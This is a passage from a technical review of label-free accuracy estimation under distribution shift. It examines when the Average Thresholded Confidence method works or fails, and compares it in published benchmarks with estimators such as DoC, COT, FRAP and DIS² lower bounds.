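With the cut at 0.5, the true error could be 18.0% or 9.1%, and the available data is the same in both cases. ATC therefore gives the same estimate either way. That estimate could match at most one of the two errors, and here it matches neither.

With the cut at 0, the explanations agree, and ATC is right under both. Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but this case is an exception. One term of their derivation has the wrong sign. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the shares of inputs from the lower curve on the source and the target, and let $\phi_1(x)$ and $\phi_2(x)$ be the two curves. With the sign corrected, the difference between the errors is

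$$\text{err}_{\text{cov}} - \text{err}_{\text{label}} = (\alpha - \beta)\left[\int_{f(x)=1} g(x)\,dx - \int_{f(x)=0} g(x)\,dx\right], \qquad g(x) = \frac{\phi_1(x)\,\phi_2(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

The errors are equal if the classifier's cut divides the area under *g* in half. When the source classes are equally common, *g* is symmetric around the midpoint between the curves, so a cut at 0 halves the area. The corollary still holds, because it requires only that the errors differ for one classifier.

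### The balance condition on the target

ATC's estimate of target accuracy is exactly right only when false accepts and false rejects are equally common on the target. Checking this balance condition requires target labels. The condition depends on the classifier and its scores as well as the data, so it may hold for one network and fail for another on the same target.

Garg and colleagues expect ATC to work when the shift leaves the relative distribution of inputs among false accepts and false rejects unchanged. They believe this holds in general but don't prove it. The condition is also equivalent to the estimate being correct, so it gives little help in deciding beforehand which shifts are safe.

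Garg returned to this difficulty a year later in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023). They write that the error under shift cannot be bounded without assumptions, and that anyone who relies on a method because it did well in experiments is implicitly assuming that its condition will hold for future shifts too. They consider the conditions behind ATC and similar methods too opaque to judge in a given case.

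Their own method trains a second classifier to agree with the first on source data and to disagree with it as much as possible on target data. It assumes that, from source to target, disagreement with the first classifier rises at least as much for the second classifier as for the true labels. Apart from sampling error, this assumption also holds exactly when the method's bound is valid. The assumption has the advantage of being a claim about how complicated the true labels are, which developers may have other evidence about.

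A shift can upset the balance in two ways. Let $g_t(s)$ be the density of target predictions with score *s*, and let $q_t(s)$ be the fraction of those predictions that are correct. Then

$$\text{estimated accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = \int_{s \geq \tau} \big(1 - q_t(s)\big)\, g_t(s)\, ds \; - \int_{s < \tau} q_t(s)\, g_t(s)\, ds$$

The first integral is the fraction of false accepts and the second is the fraction of false rejects. A shift may change how many predictions receive each score, how reliable predictions with a given score are, or both.

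*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* names two requirements for ATC. The relation between scores and errors must be stable, meaning that $q_t(s)$ is the same as on the source, and the shift must be a covariate shift. The estimate can still be wrong when both hold, as a constructed case below shows.

Covariate shift isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose two predictions score above the threshold, one correct and one wrong, and a change in the labelling swaps which one is correct. The relation between inputs and labels has changed, but the numbers of false accepts and false rejects stay the same. A developer would have no reason to count on such a coincidence.

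### A calibrated classifier that ATC misjudges

ATC's estimate can be wrong even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated on both the source and target distributions, as the following hypothetical case shows.

On the source, the scores are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.8, so the source accuracy is 80%. The threshold must have 20% of these scores below it, so it is 0.68. On the target, the scores are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9.

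| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% |
| ATC estimate | 80% | 100% |
| False accepts | 12.8% | 20% |
| False rejects | 12.8% | 0% |

The true accuracy hasn't changed, and average confidence estimates it correctly. ATC's estimate is 100% because no target score is below 0.68, but a fifth of the predictions are still wrong, all of them false accepts. ATC can also underestimate accuracy. If the target scores were spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.67, its estimate would be zero, although 63.5% of the predictions would be correct.

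This case meets both conditions from the radar paper. A prediction with a score of 0.75 is correct 75% of the time on either distribution, so the relation between scores and errors does not change. The shift can also be a pure covariate shift, in which the target draws more of its inputs from the middle of the range and each input keeps its label probabilities. The number of predictions at each score changes, but ATC's estimate changes only when predictions move across the threshold.

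Average confidence estimates accuracy correctly here because the case assumes that the classifier is calibrated on the target distribution. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, treats calibration as an assumption that may not hold once the incoming data drifts.

ATC doesn't require calibrated scores. Squaring every source score would destroy the calibration, but the source estimate would stay at the correct 80%, by the Ordering Lemma of Maaz and colleagues.

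### A toy model in which ATC works

Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which accuracy changes a lot and ATC's estimate matches it exactly. The model comes from earlier research on spurious features, which usually accompany the label but do not determine it. For example, when telling cows from camels, the animal's shape is a reliable feature and a grass or sand background is a spurious one.

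Each input in the model has one reliable and one spurious feature, and the label *y* is +1 or −1. The reliable feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ always has the same sign as the label. It is spread evenly between a margin $\gamma$ and an upper limit *c* for class +1, and between −*c* and −$\gamma$ for class −1. The spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ equals *y* in the majority group of inputs and −*y* in the minority group. The shift changes the minority group's share of inputs.

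The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features:

$$z = w_{\text{inv}}\, x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}\, x_{\text{sp}}$$

The classifier predicts +1 if *z* is positive and −1 if *z* is negative, with confidence $1/(1 + e^{-|z|})$. Confidence rises with $|z|$, so ATC can use $|z|$ as its score.

A classifier that ignored the spurious feature would make no mistakes, but training typically gives that feature some weight. A finite sample contains few minority examples, which tend to lie far from the boundary between the classes. A training method that maximizes the gap between classes can then widen it by using the spurious feature. Stopping after a limited number of training steps also leaves some weight on the spurious feature, even with plenty of data.

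Let the margin be 0.1, the upper limit 1, and the weights 1 for the reliable feature and 0.5 for the spurious one. The classes are symmetric, so it is enough to consider class +1. In the majority group, *z* is $x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5$, which is between 0.6 and 1.5, so every prediction is correct. In the minority group, *z* is $x_{\text{inv}} - 0.5$, so the prediction is wrong whenever $x_{\text{inv}}$ is below 0.5. That interval is 0.4 long out of a total of 0.9, so the classifier gets 44.4% of the minority group wrong.

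The ATC threshold on $|z|$ is 0.2. Minority inputs fall below it when $x_{\text{inv}}$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, an interval whose length is again 0.4, and no majority input falls below it.

| Reliable feature (minority group, class +1) | Share of the group | Prediction | Score $\lvert z\rvert$ | Type of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 22.2% | wrong | above 0.2 | false accept |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 22.2% | wrong | below 0.2 | |
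| 0.5 to 0.7 | 22.2% | correct | below 0.2 | false reject |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 33.3% | correct | above 0.2 | |

If 10% of source inputs belong to the minority group, the source error is 4.4%, and 4.4% of the scores are below the threshold. If the minority share rises to 50% on the target, the true error and ATC's estimate of it both rise to 22.2%. Average confidence is far below the accuracy in both cases, at 72.0% against 95.6% on the source and 64.7% against 77.8% on the target. Garg and colleagues also found that average confidence failed in their simulation of this model, and they attribute this to the classifier's poor calibration.

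### Theorem 3 and its main assumption

Theorem 3 of Garg and colleagues extends this result to any classifier of this form with a positive weight on the reliable feature, and to a threshold fitted on a finite sample. Let $p_{\text{sp}}$ be the share of source inputs in the majority group, and suppose that the classifier gives the spurious feature a positive weight. If the number of source examples *n* satisfies

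$$n \geq \frac{2 \log(4/\delta)}{(1 - p_{\text{sp}})^2}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap between the estimated and the true target error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n\,(1 - p_{\text{sp}})}}$$

This holds for every minority share on the target. If the weight on the spurious feature is negative, the mistakes occur in the majority group instead, and $p_{\text{sp}}$ replaces $1 - p_{\text{sp}}$ in the bound.

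The proof has three steps. First, all the mistakes are in the minority group, and they all score lower than any majority input, so the threshold falls within the range of minority scores and below every majority score. Second, the threshold makes the number of minority examples scoring below it in the sample equal to the number of minority mistakes. Third, this equality also holds on the target, because changing the minority share multiplies both quantities by the same factor. Hoeffding's inequality and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality account for the sampling error, as in the guarantee on source data.

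Only minority examples help determine where the threshold should be. The condition on *n* makes it likely that the sample contains at least half the expected number of them. With a 10% minority share and $\delta$ = 0.05, the condition requires 877 source examples. The bound is still very loose at that size, at 24 percentage points. It falls to 7.1 points with 10,000 examples, and reaching one point would take about 507,000.

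The proof's key assumption is that the shift changes the proportions of the two groups but not the distribution of inputs within each group. In the cow and camel example, cows on sand may be more common in the target data, but they must look like the cows on sand in the source data.

Keeping the groups fixed is not enough in general. It is enough in the toy model because false accepts and false rejects are equally common within each group (22.2% each in the minority group and zero in the majority group), so any mix of the two groups is balanced. Suppose instead that false accepts exceeded false rejects by ten points in one group and fell short of them by ten points in the other. A source with equal numbers from both groups would be balanced overall, but ATC would overestimate accuracy by eight points on a target with 90% of its inputs from the first group.

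### When the groups themselves change

Garg and colleagues show that ATC can fail in the same model if the reliable feature has a smaller upper limit in the target. In the numerical example, if the minority share stays at 50% and the limit falls from 1 to 0.6, minority inputs of class +1 lie between 0.1 and 0.6. The prediction is wrong for the 80% of this group below 0.5, so the true error is 40%. Only the 60% between 0.3 and 0.6 score below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error of 30%.

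The reduction removes the inputs between 0.6 and 0.7, which were false rejects on the source, and leaves all the false accepts in place. False accepts are now 20% of all target predictions and false rejects are 10%. The effect of other limits can be calculated in the same way:

| Upper limit on the target | True error | Error estimated by ATC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.8 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
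| 0.7 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.6 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Garg and colleagues say that shrinking the range leads ATC to overestimate accuracy, but a small reduction does no harm here. Down to a limit of 0.7, the shift removes only correct predictions above the threshold, so the balance holds and ATC's estimate matches the rising error exactly. As the limit falls further, from 0.7 to 0.5, the true error rises from 33.3% to 50% while the estimated error drops from 33.3% to 25%, so a developer who watched only the estimate would conclude that the classifier was recovering.

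Raising the lower end of the range makes the estimate too pessimistic. With the upper limit back at 1 and the margin raised from 0.1 to 0.3, the false accepts disappear but the false rejects remain. ATC then estimates an error of 28.6%, while the true error is 14.3%.

In all these cases, the sign of the reliable feature determines the label on both source and target, so this is covariate shift, and every target input could also have occurred on the source. The relation between scores and errors can still change, because inputs with very different chances of being classified correctly can receive the same score. Among predictions with $|z|$ between 0.1 and 0.4, half are correct on the source. With the upper limit at 0.6, none are correct on the target, because the correct ones on the source had a reliable feature between 0.6 and 0.9.

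The true target error can be calculated from the same data. With the upper limit at 0.6, minority inputs are five times as common on the target as on the source, and the inputs that remain are 1.8 times as dense within their group, so each source mistake should count nine times. The source error is 4.44%, and nine times that is 40%, which is the true target error. This calculation requires knowing how common each input is on both distributions, which is easy with two features but very difficult with photographs. ATC avoids this difficulty by reducing each input to one score, but this discards the information needed to correct the estimate.

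## How accurate ATC has been against other estimators

Without labels, a developer cannot check whether false accepts and false rejects balance on a new target, so the evidence for ATC is mostly experimental. ATC did best in the first large comparison, in 2022. In later comparisons it has ranked anywhere from first to near the bottom, depending on the other estimators tested, the networks and the measure of success.

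### The rival estimators

Let $\text{acc}_s$ be the classifier's accuracy on the source validation data, and let $\bar{c}_s$ and $\bar{c}_t$ be the mean of its largest probability on source and target. Average confidence (AC) takes the target mean at face value:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t = \bar{c}_t$$

Calibration on the target would make this estimate exact.

Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

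$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t = \text{acc}_s - (\bar{c}_s - \bar{c}_t)$$

DoC allows for a miscalibrated classifier but assumes that the miscalibration is the same on the source and the target. If a network is five points overconfident on the source, DoC's estimate is correct only if the network is also five points overconfident on the target. In the ten-example case, mean confidence falls by 10.2 points, from 85% to 74.8%, so DoC subtracts 10.2 points from the source accuracy of 80% and estimates a target accuracy of 69.8%.

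Garg and colleagues print both formulas as estimates of error, which wrongly makes the estimated error rise with confidence. In this example, their version of DoC would give an error of 9.8%, so the estimated accuracy would rise to 90.2% as confidence fell. The slip seems to affect only the text, because using a confident classifier's mean confidence as its error would produce far larger mistakes than they report. Deng and colleagues print the correct versions.

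Importance re-weighting (IM) sorts predictions into bins by confidence. It measures the accuracy of each bin on the source, then averages these accuracies according to how full each bin is on the target:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \text{acc}_s(b)$$

Here $n_b$ of the *n* target inputs fall in bin *b*. IM assumes that predictions with a given confidence are equally reliable on source and target. It would give the right answer for the calibrated classifier, described earlier, that ATC misjudges. But its estimate depends on the choice of bins. When Garg and colleagues simulated their toy model, IM missed the true accuracy with 100 bins of equal size and recovered it with more than five bins of equal width.

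Generalized disagreement equality (GDE) needs a second network $f'$, trained on the same data with a different random seed. The estimate is the fraction of target inputs on which the two agree:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) = f'(x_i)\}$$

With two classes, if each network has error *e* and both are wrong on a fraction *b* of the inputs, they disagree on a fraction $2(e - b)$. GDE uses this disagreement as its estimate of the error, which is correct only when *b* is half of *e*. For example, two networks with 20% error that are both wrong on 15% of inputs disagree on 10%, so GDE estimates their accuracy at 90% instead of 80%. A suitable form of calibration on the target prevents this mismatch on average over many training runs. GDE also doubles the training compute because it requires a second network.

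Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) adds information about how common each class should be. It assigns every target input to a class so that each class receives a fixed share of the inputs, and it chooses the assignment *a* with the highest average probability:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t = \max_a \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{a(i)}(x_i)$$

The name comes from an equivalent description, in which $1 - p_j$ is the cost of moving a prediction to complete certainty in class *j* and the estimated error is the lowest average cost. Without the fixed shares, every input would go to its most probable class and the estimate would equal average confidence (AC), so COT never gives a higher estimate than AC. Suppose a classifier calls every photograph a dog with confidence 0.9, although half of them should be cats. COT must assign half the photographs to "cat", where their probability is 0.1, so it estimates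 an accuracy of 50%, while AC estimates 90%. COT's main assumption is that the shares are right for the target, so label shift can make its estimate inaccurate.

Agreement-on-the-line uses a whole collection of networks. For each pair, it measures how often the two agree on the source and how often they agree on the target, neither of which requires labels. After a transformation by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, these pairs of numbers often lie close to a straight line with slope *a* and intercept *b*. The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line:

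$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t = \Phi\big(a\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_s) + b\big)$$

For example, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, a source accuracy of 90% becomes a target accuracy of about 78%. The comparisons below don't include this method, so they don't show how it ranks against ATC.

### The 2022 tests

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with AC, DoC, IM and GDE. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used 95 corrupted versions of the test images, covering 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also tested natural shifts, using newly collected photographs, sketches, satellite images from later years, microscope images from other laboratory batches, and product reviews by people not in the training data.

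They trained DenseNet121 networks on most of the image datasets and repeated those experiments with ResNets. They fine-tuned DistilBERT for text and trained a small fully connected network for MNIST. All training used standard settings, and the results are averages over four random seeds. The table gives the mean absolute estimation error (MAE), in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

| Target datasets | AC | DoC | IM | GDE | ATC, largest probability | ATC, negative entropy |
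|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 10.12 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 10.20 | 6.55 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| MNIST, other digit collections | 14.81 | 14.56 | 15.99 | 24.42 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.84 | 4.45 | 4.31 | 5.74 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Microscope images (RxRx1) | 4.84 | 5.98 | 5.72 | 6.03 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
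| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row and in the other 13 groups of the main experiment. Garg and colleagues describe it as two to four times more accurate than earlier methods, but the advantage varied widely. On the natural ImageNet shifts, ATC with negative entropy had about a seventh of the error of the next best method. On the microscope images, its error was only 8% lower, and when a ResNet replaced the DenseNet, ATC had a higher error than average confidence (5.63 points compared with 5.21).

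Temperature scaling helped the other methods more than it helped ATC. On the natural ImageNet shifts, it cut the error of average confidence from 18.13 points to 6.02, but ATC with negative entropy had an error of only 2.06 without scaling, lower than every other method's error with scaling. On ImageNet corruptions, the exception described earlier, scaling raised ATC's error from 2.61 to 4.89. Garg and colleagues write that ATC beat the other methods even when only the others had temperature scaling. That holds for nearly all their results, but not for corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes, where unscaled ATC with the largest probability had an error of 5.93, compared with 5.41 for GDE.

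GDE's accuracy varied the most among the other estimators. It came second to ATC on corrupted images, but its MAE was 16 to 25 points on MNIST and both text datasets. Two networks that share many mistakes would produce such large errors, although the MAE does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. ATC's errors were much larger on subpopulations absent from training.

### Judging an estimate by its purpose

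An estimator can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, an estimator that always returns an accuracy five points too high has an MAE of 5, which would be respectable in the table above, and it ranks any set of models correctly. But its estimate is useless as a guaranteed minimum, because the true accuracy is always lower.

Developers may want a close estimate of accuracy, a reliable lower bound, or only a ranking of candidate models. In research since 2022, different estimators have performed best for these purposes.

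### Close estimates

In a 2023 comparison by Rosenfeld and Garg, ATC was slightly more accurate than COT, a newer estimator. They tested both, along with AC and DoC, on 11 image datasets, using DenseNet and ResNet networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained some networks on source data alone and others with methods that also learn from unlabelled target data. They applied temperature scaling for all the estimators and used negative entropy as ATC's confidence score. ATC's mean absolute error was 6.70 points, against 6.89 for COT, 10.46 for DoC and 10.55 for AC.

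These averages exclude networks with domain-adversarial training, which penalises internal features that reveal whether an input came from the source or the target. On those networks COT had a slightly lower error, at 8.12 points against 8.38 for ATC. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) repeated most of this comparison, added a dataset of online comments, and found nearly the same errors. On ordinary networks the error was 6.63 points for ATC and 6.95 for COT, and on domain-adversarial ones it was 8.30 for ATC and 8.08 for COT.

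The 2026 method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, called FRAP, brings in a second opinion from a foundation model. This is a large network, trained on images and captions from many sources, that classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. The experiments use two such models, CLIP and SigLIP. FRAP works as follows:

1. Rescale the foundation model's scores with a single temperature, chosen so that its probabilities on the unlabelled target are as close as possible to those of the classifier under test.
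2. For each input, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability, and add up the products to get a score.
4. Set a threshold on this score with ATC's rule and count the target inputs below it as errors.

For example, suppose the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the foundation model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.65. If it gives them 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the score falls to 0.54. ATC's usual scores would be the same in both cases because they depend only on the classifier.

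The paper compares FRAP with eight other estimators, including ATC with both of its scores. The networks were DenseNets, ResNets and, for MNIST, a small convolutional network, each trained with three seeds and saved at several stages of training. FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average MAE over 18 groups of targets. COTT, a variant of COT that thresholds the cost of each assignment instead of averaging the costs, was close behind. The two versions of ATC ranked fifth and sixth of the 11 entries.

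Much of this ranking depends on four groups based on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The second column of the table shows the average of the published errors without those groups.

| Method | MAE, all 18 groups | MAE, 14 groups without CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 6.91 |
| COTT | 6.72 | 5.22 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 | 6.32 |
| COT | 7.65 | 6.53 |
| ATC, largest probability | 8.45 | 6.70 |
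| ATC, negative entropy | 8.48 | 6.63 |

Without CIFAR, COTT has a clear lead and ATC is slightly more accurate than FRAP with CLIP.

The CIFAR results may also be an unreliable test of ATC, because one of the four groups uses the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set, which comes from the same distribution as the training images. With no shift, ATC and DoC should both return the validation accuracy, apart from sampling error. Yet ATC was off by 12.65 points when it used the largest probability as its confidence score, and DoC was off by 13.15. The validation accuracy must therefore have been far from the test accuracy, which could happen if the networks had been trained on the validation images. ATC requires validation images that were not used for training.

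The MNIST results also conflict with those from 2022. On the same three target collections, average confidence had an error of 14.81 points in 2022 and ATC had at most 3.50, but in the newer results average confidence had 1.97 and ATC had at least 10.27. The network and the training stages were different, but Garg and colleagues had reported that their results also held when they stopped training early. The reversal is a reason to doubt that either ranking will hold for a new network.

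It is also unclear how much of FRAP's accuracy comes from the foundation model. Replacing the foundation model's output with random probabilities raised the average error to 8.10 points, still below ATC's. Treating the foundation model's predictions as the true labels gave larger errors, 10.32 points for CLIP and 9.21 for SigLIP. The lowest average error in the paper, 5.65 points, came from SigLIP with its temperature fixed in advance. Learning the temperature from the target, as step 1 prescribes, raised the error to 7.32.

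FRAP runs a large second model on every target input. COT and COTT don't, but their computation grows with at least the square of the number of classes. ATC only counts the inputs whose confidence is above a threshold, so a slightly larger error may be acceptable where computing power is scarce.

### Safe lower bounds

ATC usually overestimates accuracy, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. Rosenfeld and Garg found that it did so on 70% of the shifts they tested, and on 82% for networks with domain-adversarial training. For ordinary networks, the overestimates averaged 8.4 points. Together with the overall MAE, this implies that the underestimates averaged about 2.7 points and that ATC's estimates were about five points too high on average.

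ATC's overestimates also grew as true accuracy fell, so it was least reliable for the classifiers that most needed attention. COT, DoC and AC had the same problem, and on ordinary networks they overestimated even more often than ATC.

Rosenfeld and Garg tried lowering the estimates by a safety margin. For each estimator, they learned a shift or a scaling factor on all the datasets but one and applied it to the dataset left out. The adjusted estimates came fairly close to the intended rate of safe predictions but did not reach it, and their MAE rose above that of the bound they propose.

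This bound, called DIS², comes from the second classifier described earlier, which learns to disagree with the first on the target. They call it the critic. Let $D_s$ and $D_t$ be the fractions of source and target inputs on which the two disagree. With $n_s$ source examples and $n_t$ target inputs, and provided the critic's disagreement rises at least as much as the true error does, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

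$$\text{acc}_t \geq \text{acc}_s - (D_t - D_s) - \sqrt{\frac{(n_s + 4n_t)\log(1/\delta)}{2\, n_s n_t}}$$

$\text{acc}_s$, $D_s$ and $D_t$ are measured on held-out samples. If the source accuracy is 90% and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 5% of the source and 35% of the target, the first two terms give 60%. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and $\delta$ = 0.01, the last term subtracts another 3.4 points. It would subtract 18.7 points with 68 target inputs, the size of the smallest target sets in their experiments.

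The critic is a linear classifier trained on either the network's internal features or just its logits. Using the features gives it more ways to disagree with the classifier, which makes the bound more likely to hold but looser. A poorly chosen training loss leaves the critic agreeing with the classifier more than it has to, which makes the bound too high. Rosenfeld and Garg derive a loss that penalises the critic when its logit for the classifier's predicted class is high relative to the average of its other logits.

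Mishra and Liu argue that DIS² is more pessimistic than necessary when source and target overlap. In the overlap, the critic has to agree with the classifier on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs that look the same. Their method, ODD, trains another small network to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. It then trains the critic, weighting the disagreement on each target input by the probability that the input comes from the target. A target input that could easily belong to the source therefore has little influence. ODD assumes that, within the overlap, the classifier is at least as accurate on the target as on the source.

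On 4,000 artificial datasets with two features, ODD's bound came closer to the true accuracy than that of DIS² as the overlap grew. Mishra and Liu also ran both bounds and the four estimators on real datasets, with these results for networks without domain-adversarial training:

| Method | MAE | Shifts with overestimated accuracy | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.86 | 90.1% | 11.87 |
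| DoC | 10.52 | 83.5% | 12.30 |
| COT | 6.95 | 74.7% | 8.58 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 6.63 | 71.4% | 8.20 |
| ODD, logits | 11.90 | 6.6% | 2.90 |
| DIS², logits | 15.25 | 1.1% | 1.71 |
| ODD, features | 25.38 | 1.1% | 3.14 |
| DIS², features | 28.41 | 0% | none |

ATC had the lowest MAE of all the methods but was unsafe on more than two thirds of the shifts. ODD with logits was more than three points closer to the true accuracy than DIS² with logits, but it was less safe. With $\delta$ at 0.01, the bound should fail on at most 1% of shifts, but ODD's failed on 6.6%. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates how much the source and target overlap.

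Domain-adversarial training weakens both bounds. It removes the features that a critic would use to treat the target differently from the source, so the critic may rarely disagree with the classifier on the target even when the classifier is often wrong. On networks trained this way, DIS² with logits overestimated accuracy on 25% of shifts and ODD on 27%. Although ODD was designed as a bound, ODD with logits also had the lowest MAE on these networks, at 7.39 against 8.30 for ATC.

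Without its sampling term, DIS² is an ordinary estimate. In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, this version had the lowest MAE on domain-adversarial networks, 6.39 points. Mishra and Liu measured 9.37 for the same version, worse than ATC, so its advantage is doubtful.

### Tracking accuracy and ranking models

Many recent methods compute a score that should rise or fall linearly with accuracy, rather than an estimate of the accuracy itself. Researchers judge these scores by $R^2$, which is 1 when a straight line fits perfectly, and by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes these as the standard measures for such scores. The paper's own score is the size of the change that one training step on the target would make to the network's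 last layer.

To convert a score like this into an accuracy, developers need to fit a line relating the two, using labelled datasets with various shifts. They can make these datasets by corrupting labelled source images, but then the line fitted to corruptions has to hold for the real target. ATC needs no such line, and a high $R^2$ for another score does not mean that its accuracy estimates would be closer than ATC's.

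Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores by these measures in 2025. They argue that confidence misses half of the relevant information, because a network that fails under shift often assigns most inputs to a few classes, and may do so confidently. They therefore also consider dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. Their preferred score combines the two. It arranges the probabilities in a matrix *P* with one row for each of the *n* inputs and one column for each of the *k* classes, and computes

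$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n, k)\, n}}$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert P \rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. With two inputs and two classes, the score is 1 if the network assigns the inputs to different classes with certainty. It drops to 0.71 if the network assigns both to the same class with certainty, and to 0.5 if every probability is one half. Average confidence would be 1 in both of the first two cases.

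They first tested how well each score tracks one network's accuracy across many datasets. The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers and two versions of CLIP. The targets were corrupted images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species), and ImageNet-3D, whose corruptions account for scene depth. They then tested whether each score could rank many networks on a single target, using 270 models on variants of ImageNet, 65 on variants of CIFAR-10, and further models on three datasets with shifts from real applications, which they group as WILDS. ATC used the largest probability as its confidence score throughout.

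| Test | AC | DoC | ATC | COT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, CIFAR-10 ($R^2$) | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| One network, CUB-200 ($R^2$) | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| One network, ImageNet corruptions ($R^2$) | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| One network, ImageNet-3D ($R^2$) | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.975 |
| Many networks, ImageNet (rank correlation) | 0.809 | 0.935 | 0.942 | 0.879 | 0.935 |
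| Many networks, CIFAR-10 (rank correlation) | 0.592 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| Many networks, WILDS (rank correlation) | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.814 | 0.856 |

When tracking the accuracy of a single network, ATC ranked first of the 12 scores on ImageNet-3D, joint seventh on CIFAR-10, ninth on ImageNet corruptions and tenth on CUB-200. These rankings use averages over networks, and ATC's results varied widely between them. On ImageNet corruptions, its $R^2$ was 0.977 for a DenseNet but 0.409 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. The nuclear norm reached 0.967 for ConvNeXt. The 2022 tests used DenseNets and ResNets for nearly all their image datasets, so ATC's success there may not extend to newer designs.

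ATC ranks models very well when the shift is mild. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.994, the highest of all the scores. Much of this probably comes from the source labels, since source accuracy already ranks the models mostly correctly when a shift hardly changes their order. DoC differs from average confidence only in adding the gap between accuracy and confidence on the source, which raised the correlation on ImageNet-V2 from 0.709 to 0.988.

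That advantage disappears when the shift reorders the models. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, ATC's rank correlation fell to 0.220, while the nuclear norm's was 0.939. On WILDS, six of the other scores ranked the models better than ATC. The nuclear norm had the highest average rank correlation over the three groups of targets (0.883), and ATC came fifth (0.760).

The nuclear norm is lower when predictions are spread unevenly across classes, which makes it misleading when the classes really are uneven. Deng and colleagues made some classes in the ImageNet targets rarer than others and measured how well eight of the scores, not including ATC, still followed accuracy. The nuclear norm and COT became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one. AC and DoC followed accuracy closely at every level of imbalance.

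## Where the estimate fails and what repairs have been tried

Researchers have measured large errors in ATC's estimates on new subpopulations, rare classes and inputs far from the training data. Most repairs use information that a single confidence threshold does not capture, such as the predicted class or the distance to the training data.

### New subpopulations

Garg and colleagues found the largest errors on BREEDS, a group of four classification tasks built from ImageNet. BREEDS merges related ImageNet classes into broader ones, so the original classes become subpopulations. The source and target can then share the same broad classes but no subpopulations, as with the huskies in the earlier example. Each task's name includes its number of broad classes.

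The networks started from random weights because pretraining on ImageNet would have exposed them to the subpopulations meant to be new. The table gives the MAE in percentage points after temperature scaling. ATC uses negative entropy, and the rival is whichever of the other four estimators had the lowest error.

| Task | ATC, familiar subpopulations | ATC, new subpopulations | Best rival, familiar | Best rival, new |
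|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 4.19 | 6.63 | 10.47 | 20.61 |
| ENTITY-30 | 7.64 | 10.57 | 12.92 | 23.16 |
| LIVING-17 | 4.21 | 11.39 | 9.87 | 23.53 |
| NONLIVING-26 | 10.26 | 18.26 | 15.58 | 29.31 |

ATC's estimation error was 1.4 to 2.7 times as large on new subpopulations as on familiar ones. It was still 11 to 14 points lower than that of the best competing method, but an error of 18 points is too large for most deployment decisions.

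The choice of score made a large difference here. On the new subpopulations of ENTITY-13, the estimate was off by 10.28 points when the score was the largest probability and by 6.63 points when it was negative entropy. Without temperature scaling, the error with negative entropy was 12.25 points. Temperature scaling and negative entropy each reduced the error on all four tasks.

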